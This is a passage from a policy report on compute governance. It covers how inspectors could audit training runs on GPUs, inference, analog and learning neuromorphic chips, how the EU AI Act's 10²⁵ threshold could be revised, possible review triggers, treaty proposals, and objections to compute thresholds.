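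Averaging does not correct for drift in the stored weights, so a re-run on a different day could give a very different answer even if the operator is honest. The record of an analog computation should include when the operator last programmed the weights and how they corrected for drift. The inspector should set a separate tolerance for each device.

### Chips that keep learning

All these comparisons assume that the model stays the same between the original work and the check. Some neuromorphic chips change their weights while in use. Kashif and colleagues explain why this causes difficulty for each of the usual kinds of audit:

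- An auditor who tests only a model's answers learns how it behaved that day, and it may behave differently after more learning.
- An auditor who inspects the weights may find that the chip cannot export them, or that they have changed before the inspection is over.
- An auditor who relies on documents about the training data may find none, because the device learned from whatever its sensors picked up.

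Monitoring changes in memory does not help identify training either. Constantly changing weights suggest training on a GPU, but they are part of normal operation on these chips.

An auditor can still certify a dated version of a chip that keeps learning, so Kashif and colleagues go too far when they conclude that learning on the chip makes audit and certification "obsolete". If the chip can export its weights, the operator could save a copy every month, and the auditor could test that copy and compare it with the previous one. If the device also logged its inputs, the auditor could replay them from one copy and check whether the learning rule produces the next. Replaying the inputs would work best on digital chips. It would also require storing everything the device sensed, which may be unacceptable for a medical monitor or a home camera.

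An auditor who cannot read a device's weights can still test its behaviour repeatedly. Suppose a device recognises 980 of 1,000 standard examples in January and 910 in March. The auditor knows that its behaviour has changed, although not why. The auditor should turn learning off during the test if the chip allows it, so that the device does not learn from the examples. The weight-change ratio described earlier could indicate when an extra test is worthwhile. A fixed test could still miss a dangerous response to a rare input. Nobody can recover the exact state of a device between two saved copies unless the device logged its inputs.

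### A plan for GPUs, inference chips and one analog device

Suppose the 60-day run used 4,000 GPUs for training and 8,000 inference chips for sampling. One analog device ran a small model that scored the samples, so its scores influenced what the main model learned. The device has the speed estimated earlier for an enlarged flash chip, about 460 trillion operations a second. An inspector could proceed as follows:

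1. **Compare the hardware with the registry and collect the hours.** At their peak speeds, all the chips together could have performed about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Simple records therefore establish that the run stayed below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. They do not settle whether it passed the EU's 10²⁵.
2. **Measure traffic between the groups.** The number of 200-gigabyte transfers from the GPUs to the inference chips should match the number of training rounds in the developer's log.
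3. **Ask for attestation.** The GPUs can prove their identity and firmware. If the inference chips cannot, the inspector should confirm their serial numbers on site and treat their operations as unproven.
4. **Put current probes on a random sample of inference chips.** If 80 of the 8,000 are doing undeclared work, 300 probes have about a 95% chance of covering at least one of them, provided the work stays on the same chips. At the rate in Kimpson's test, those probes would also raise about 34 false alarms an hour, so the inspector would need a quick way to check each alarm.
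5. **Re-run some of the work.** The inspector repeats randomly chosen training segments on the same model of GPU and checks a sample of the generated text on the same inference chips.
6. **Test the analog device against a digital copy of its scoring model.** The inspector gives both the same samples and compares the scores, with a tolerance based on repeated runs that the inspector has witnessed.

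Using the probes is the least certain step. All the error rates for classifiers and current probes come from Nvidia GPUs, and none comes from a cluster that combines several makers' chips. The inspector would have to measure new error rates on the inference chips before relying on an alarm or its absence.

| Part of the cluster | What the inspector can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
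| GPUs | Their identity, their maximum compute and whether the sampled segments match the log | Whether segments outside the sample are genuine |
| Inference chips | Their maximum compute and how often they received new weights | Their exact number of operations, if they have no trustworthy meter, and how well current probes work on them |
| Analog device | Its maximum compute and how closely its scores usually match the digital copy | Whether it scores a few unusual samples differently |
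| Links between groups | How much data passed and when | What the data contained, if the operator encrypts it |

The analog device could have performed at most 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, about 0.02% of the run's total. Its scores matter more than its compute because they help determine which answers the main model learns to give. If random noise typically changes a score by 0.5, the inspector could not see a bias of 0.05 in a single score. Averaging 10,000 scores reduces the noise to about 0.005, which makes the bias obvious. But if the device favoured only answers on one rare topic, the inspector would probably miss it unless the test included enough samples on that topic.

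## Revising the rules as hardware changes

Inspectors can check chips only against the rules in force, which become outdated as hardware improves. Regulators can set a fixed threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations, or use an adaptable definition, such as chips "functionally equivalent" to those already controlled.

With a fixed threshold, developers and exporters can know in advance whether a duty applies, but the number of chips it represents falls as chips become more powerful. The US limit on renting chips to restricted companies, 12 million TPP, equals 758 of Nvidia's H100s but only 223 of its newer B300s. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told the Bureau of Industry and Security that some members' products had almost quadrupled in TPP over two years, and that these members expected future products to double or triple it again. At double or triple the B300's TPP, the limit would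 equal 112 or 75 chips, making the rule stricter without any official decision to tighten it.

An adaptable definition lasts longer but gives officials more discretion. EU law combines a fixed threshold with a power to designate models below it as posing "systemic risk". *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the flexibility of this term builds uncertainty about these models into the AI Act rather than resolving it. The United Kingdom has no threshold, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. Ansari points out that this avoids a threshold that goes out of date but relies on developers continuing to cooperate.

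A fixed numerical threshold works well for hardware as long as everyone can measure chips against it. Officials need discretion mainly for chips that the threshold does not fit, and they should have a deadline for replacing case-by-case decisions with a published method.

### How the EU can change its threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons, but contains no formula or timetable. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, which amends part of a law without new legislation. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97* sets out the procedure:

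1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Either body can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both say early that they will not object.

The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time.

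The Commission could clearly use this procedure to change 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, but it is less clear whether it could change what counts as an operation. Article 3 defines a floating-point operation, and Article 97 does not let the Commission amend Article 3. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the Commission power over "thresholds", "benchmarks and indicators", so the Commission might try to change the unit there, but a developer could challenge that in court. If someone trained a powerful model partly on analog chips, it would be safer to designate that model individually and explain the counting method in guidelines. A lasting change to the definition would probably need new legislation.

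### Proposals since 2025

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, contains the most detailed proposal. It recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Training compute at the frontier grows four- to five-fold a year, so the threshold would have to rise to between 4 and 5 × 10²⁶ after a year to cover the same group.

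Erben and colleagues compare three ways to keep the threshold current. The Commission could tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run. This needs little work, but a laboratory that disclosed a run of 10²⁷ operations would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ for everyone, which gives companies a reason to time their disclosures. The method would also work badly with new hardware, because a run whose operations nobody could count would not move the threshold. Scheduled reviews are more predictable but may come too late after a sudden advance. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, and also suggest formal reviews twice a year.

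Continuous assessment is the best of these for unusual chips, since staff who follow the hardware would notice a measurement problem before it affected a real case. It also takes the most staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models has 36 people. If the threshold covered 20 models, each would have almost two people. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. At the upper end, each person would have more than 50 models.

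Raising the threshold also has a drawback, because fewer developers would have to monitor their models after release. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, notes that developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no comparable duty. The 60-day run described earlier used 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. Under a threshold of 10²⁶, the developer of the resulting model would no longer have to monitor it unless the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk.

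Governments have discussed changing the threshold for more than a year. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies. In February 2026, a threshold review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months. That summer's amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, so the threshold stayed at 10²⁵.

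### Three triggers for a review

Regular reviews would be more useful if particular events also triggered a review. Officials should be able to observe these events, and the response should be settled in advance. The following triggers and numbers are suggestions.

| Trigger | Evidence | Who collects it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new type of chip does a substantial share of the work in training a model that took the equivalent of 10²³ operations | Training logs, saved weights and a partial re-run | The EU's AI Office, with an independent laboratory | Publish a counting method within six months |
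| A new type of chip reaches 1% of the world's AI computing power, or one owner has the equivalent of 1,000 H100s | Foundry, packager and data-centre records | Export-control officials, or a registry if one exists | Add the chip to the registry and decide whether exports need a licence |
| A chip has no score under the existing measure, or two reasonable counts differ by more than a factor of two | Technical documents and laboratory tests | The official who classifies exports or checks compute reports | Issue a temporary conversion rule, then replace it after consultation |

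A trigger of 10²³ operations would give regulators some warning, since at the frontier's usual rate of growth it takes about three years to go from there to 10²⁵. A company that could already make the chips in volume might get there faster. Analog training is still far below the trigger. The largest simulated run described earlier used about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/55,000 of the trigger amount.

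The figure also matches the Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model. Developers of such models must answer the Commission's requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office issued its first such requests on 29 August 2026, including to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The power covers model developers, so cooperation from a company that only designs chips would be voluntary.

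For the second trigger, 1% of the world's AI computing power was about 150,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026. Matching that would take some 650,000 of the enlarged analog flash chips described earlier. The limit for a single owner is the more useful half of this trigger, because a worldwide share gives a late warning if one company owns all the chips. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, 150,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about two days, whereas 1,000 would take almost ten months. Spiking and quantum chips have no agreed speed, so officials would have to judge their importance from the number installed and what their owners use them for.

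Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission is considering whether to pool developers' forecasts of computing capacity and algorithmic efficiency. These forecasts may soon give the Commission another source of evidence, and it could ask in the same survey which types of chip each developer expects to use.

Partly analog chips and spiking chips already meet the third trigger. Under a literal reading of EU law, chips that compute with integers do too. The integer and analog cases need a clarification rather than a new restriction.

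Officials should require an independent test before starting a review, rather than rely on a company's announcement. The headline energy advantage of IBM's NorthPole, for example, shrank sharply once the GPU in the comparison served more users. A test would keep officials from writing rules around such a figure. They should also drop a temporary rule if nobody has used the chip it covers at scale after, say, two years.

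### Writing a rule takes less time than changing a chip

Governments can write rules quickly once they decide to act, but noticing a problem and agreeing on a response usually takes longer. The November 2026 rule on rented chips took effect two months before its comment period ended. In contrast, the US took about 18 months after the October 2023 rewrite of its export rules to require licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with them. In the EU, the last stage of a delegated act takes three to six months, during which frontier training compute grows by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2. The Commission should therefore choose a compute threshold that suits the date the act will apply, rather than the date it is drafted.

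On-chip meters would take an estimated five and a half to eight years to develop and become widespread. If the compute used for frontier training grew fourfold every year for that long, which is far from certain, it would increase by a factor of about 2,000 to 65,000, and a limit built permanently into the circuits would be useless by then.

Chip designers should put only the counting into hardware. A meter could record multiply-accumulates in each number format, uses of an analog grid, or spikes, and officials could decide later how to convert these counts into a total. They could also change the limit through a signed software update. But whoever controls the signing key could change the limit for every chip, so under an international agreement, several governments would need to approve each update.

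The long delay also means that work on meters has to start before a trigger is reached. Ansari warns that these mechanisms may take about as long to develop and spread as a few companies will keep dominating chip manufacturing. Once that dominance ends, a government would have to persuade many more factories to include them.

### Treaties that would restrict hardware research

International proposals mostly focus on known chips. Ansari describes Haydn Belfield's plan for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registries and licences with hardware limits on the number of operations. Both need governments to know where the important chips are. A powerful chip would undermine them if it were unregistered and its operations could not be metered.

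*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further. The draft agreement, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, would cap training compute and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That research would include designing more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

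Revisions should cover hardware because faster chips can weaken a limit that inspectors enforce by counting chips. Suppose a treaty allows unmonitored clusters up to the capacity of 16 H100s, and a new chip is ten times as fast as an H100. If inspectors keep counting chips, a developer could run 16 of the new ones unmonitored, with ten times the computing power the treaty intended to allow. Inspectors cannot convert the new chips into H100 equivalents unless the chips have an agreed speed.

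But a research ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large data centres. A small team can design and simulate a chip on ordinary computers, without the electricity use or large orders that reveal a training cluster. The same research also has uses outside AI, such as better optical circuits for communications and efficient spiking chips for medical sensors. Negotiators would have to decide which of this work counts as AI hardware, and governments outside the agreement could continue the research.

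A duty to disclose a new AI chip before volume production would be easier to enforce, because it would apply when a factory receives a large order. It would also give inspectors time to add the chip to the registry and agree on a conversion. It would not slow progress, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks superintelligence must be prevented altogether, but it is the better choice for a government that only wants to keep compute limits meaningful.

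### Objections to extending the rules at all

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, host Rob Wiblin worries that training a dangerous model may eventually take only a home computer. Monitoring everyone with enough compute would then be impractical and invasive. Heim accepts that controls on compute may not last. He answers that they buy time, and that companies and governments with far more compute should still have better models, which they could use to defend against misuse. That is a good argument for temporary rules, but it assumes that better models help defence at least as much as attack.

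New hardware strengthens this objection in one respect. If algorithms cut the operations for a task tenfold and a new chip cuts the cost of each operation tenfold, a run that cost $100 million would cost $1 million. Many more people could afford the run, and it would be harder to find because it would use less electricity. But the chip does not change the number of operations, so it does not make a compute threshold a less accurate measure of the model.

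Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research laboratory, made the best-known case against thresholds themselves in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, improvements after pre-training and extra computation at run time can all raise a model's performance. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model later outperformed by much smaller ones such as Llama-3 8B. By the usual formula, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, while training Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many.

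Erben and colleagues concede that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks and that its link with capability has weakened. They still defend it as the best available first filter, because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. A threshold used this way decides only which models deserve a closer look, and the Commission can add others. This reply is convincing for the most advanced models, but it does not answer Hooker's point for a particular danger, such as help with making biological weapons, where a small specialised model may matter more than a large general one.

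Hooker also proposed alternatives, including thresholds that move with the models being released and a risk index that combines compute with other measures. Unusual chips would complicate both, since each still includes compute. Fast inference chips also strengthen her general criticism, because they make it cheaper to give a model more computation at run time, which training thresholds don't count.

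Rules on new hardware also burden small chip designers more than large ones. Under the 2025 foundry rule, manufacturers cannot rely on performance figures from a designer that the US government has not approved. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that manufacturers then cannot calculate a chip's TPP. The association represents nearly all of the American industry by revenue and has an interest in lighter rules, but the problem is real. It is worse for unusual hardware, because start-ups design much of it and there may be no standard test. The best response is to keep duties light until a chip meets a trigger. Regulators would learn almost nothing from registering a few prototypes, and an independent test of the first samples would establish a chip's speed.

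Another option is to regulate large developers instead of hardware. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A company's duties would depend on a characteristic such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, and would cover its conduct as a whole rather than one model at a time. California already does something similar by applying its strictest duties only to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

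New hardware makes this proposal more attractive because an official can read a company's accounts without knowing whether it trained on GPUs, analog grids or spiking chips, or how many samples it generated and discarded. But ordinary progress in hardware weakens a spending limit, just as better algorithms weaken a compute threshold. If a new chip made training ten times cheaper, a company that would have spent $1 billion might spend $100 million and fall below the limit.

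Regulating developers also does not replace export controls, which govern who obtains the chips, and it does little about a foreign company that ignores another country's law. Domestic safety duties are best applied to any developer that passes either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. The spending threshold would usually cover a company using chips whose compute can't be counted, and the compute threshold would cover a small company with a very large model.

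### Which gaps matter most

The ranking below is based on how much computing power a gap affects, how soon it could matter and whether other rules would still cover the activity. It is a judgement, and the middle positions are close. The last column assumes that an analog chip unexpectedly trains a large, useful model in 2027 and goes straight into volume production.

| Gap | Rank now | Rank after early analog success |
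|---|---|---|
| Custom accelerators that no complete registry lists and no published method can reliably check | 1 | 2 |
| Inference chips below the export thresholds, and state laws that do not specify how to count generated data | 2 | 3 |
| Rentals split between providers, or inside the United States | 3 | 4 |
| SRAM chips, and servers built from chips below the thresholds | 4 | 5 |
| Analog and photonic chips with no clear TPP or place in the EU count | 5 | 1 |
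| Spiking chips that keep learning and have no agreed unit | 6 | 6 |
| Quantum processors | 7 | 7 |

Custom accelerators come first because companies already use them on a huge scale and the evidence on recognising training comes only from Nvidia's GPUs. Inference chips are a close second because they already affect both fast text generation and reinforcement learning.

An early analog success would make that gap the top priority because several controls would fail together. At the old rule's 8-bit rating, 3,261 of the enlarged flash chips would have a combined TPP of 12 million. Under the present definition they would add nothing to that total, so a supplier might not need a licence for them. The foundry presumption would not apply either if the factory used an older process. Auditors could still count the model's training, but only if they knew about the model.

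If analog chips became popular only for inference, the order would change less, and they would rank about third, beside the digital inference chips that raise similar problems. A spiking chip that trained a large model would be harder to regulate than an analog one, because regulators would have no obvious way to convert its work into a count of operations.

Officials do not have to close the gaps in this order. The Bureau of Industry and Security could start by restoring a conversion rule for analog chips, even though that gap ranks fifth, because the rule needs only a few paragraphs of text. A registry of custom accelerators needs staff, confidential records and the cooperation of the largest technology companies.
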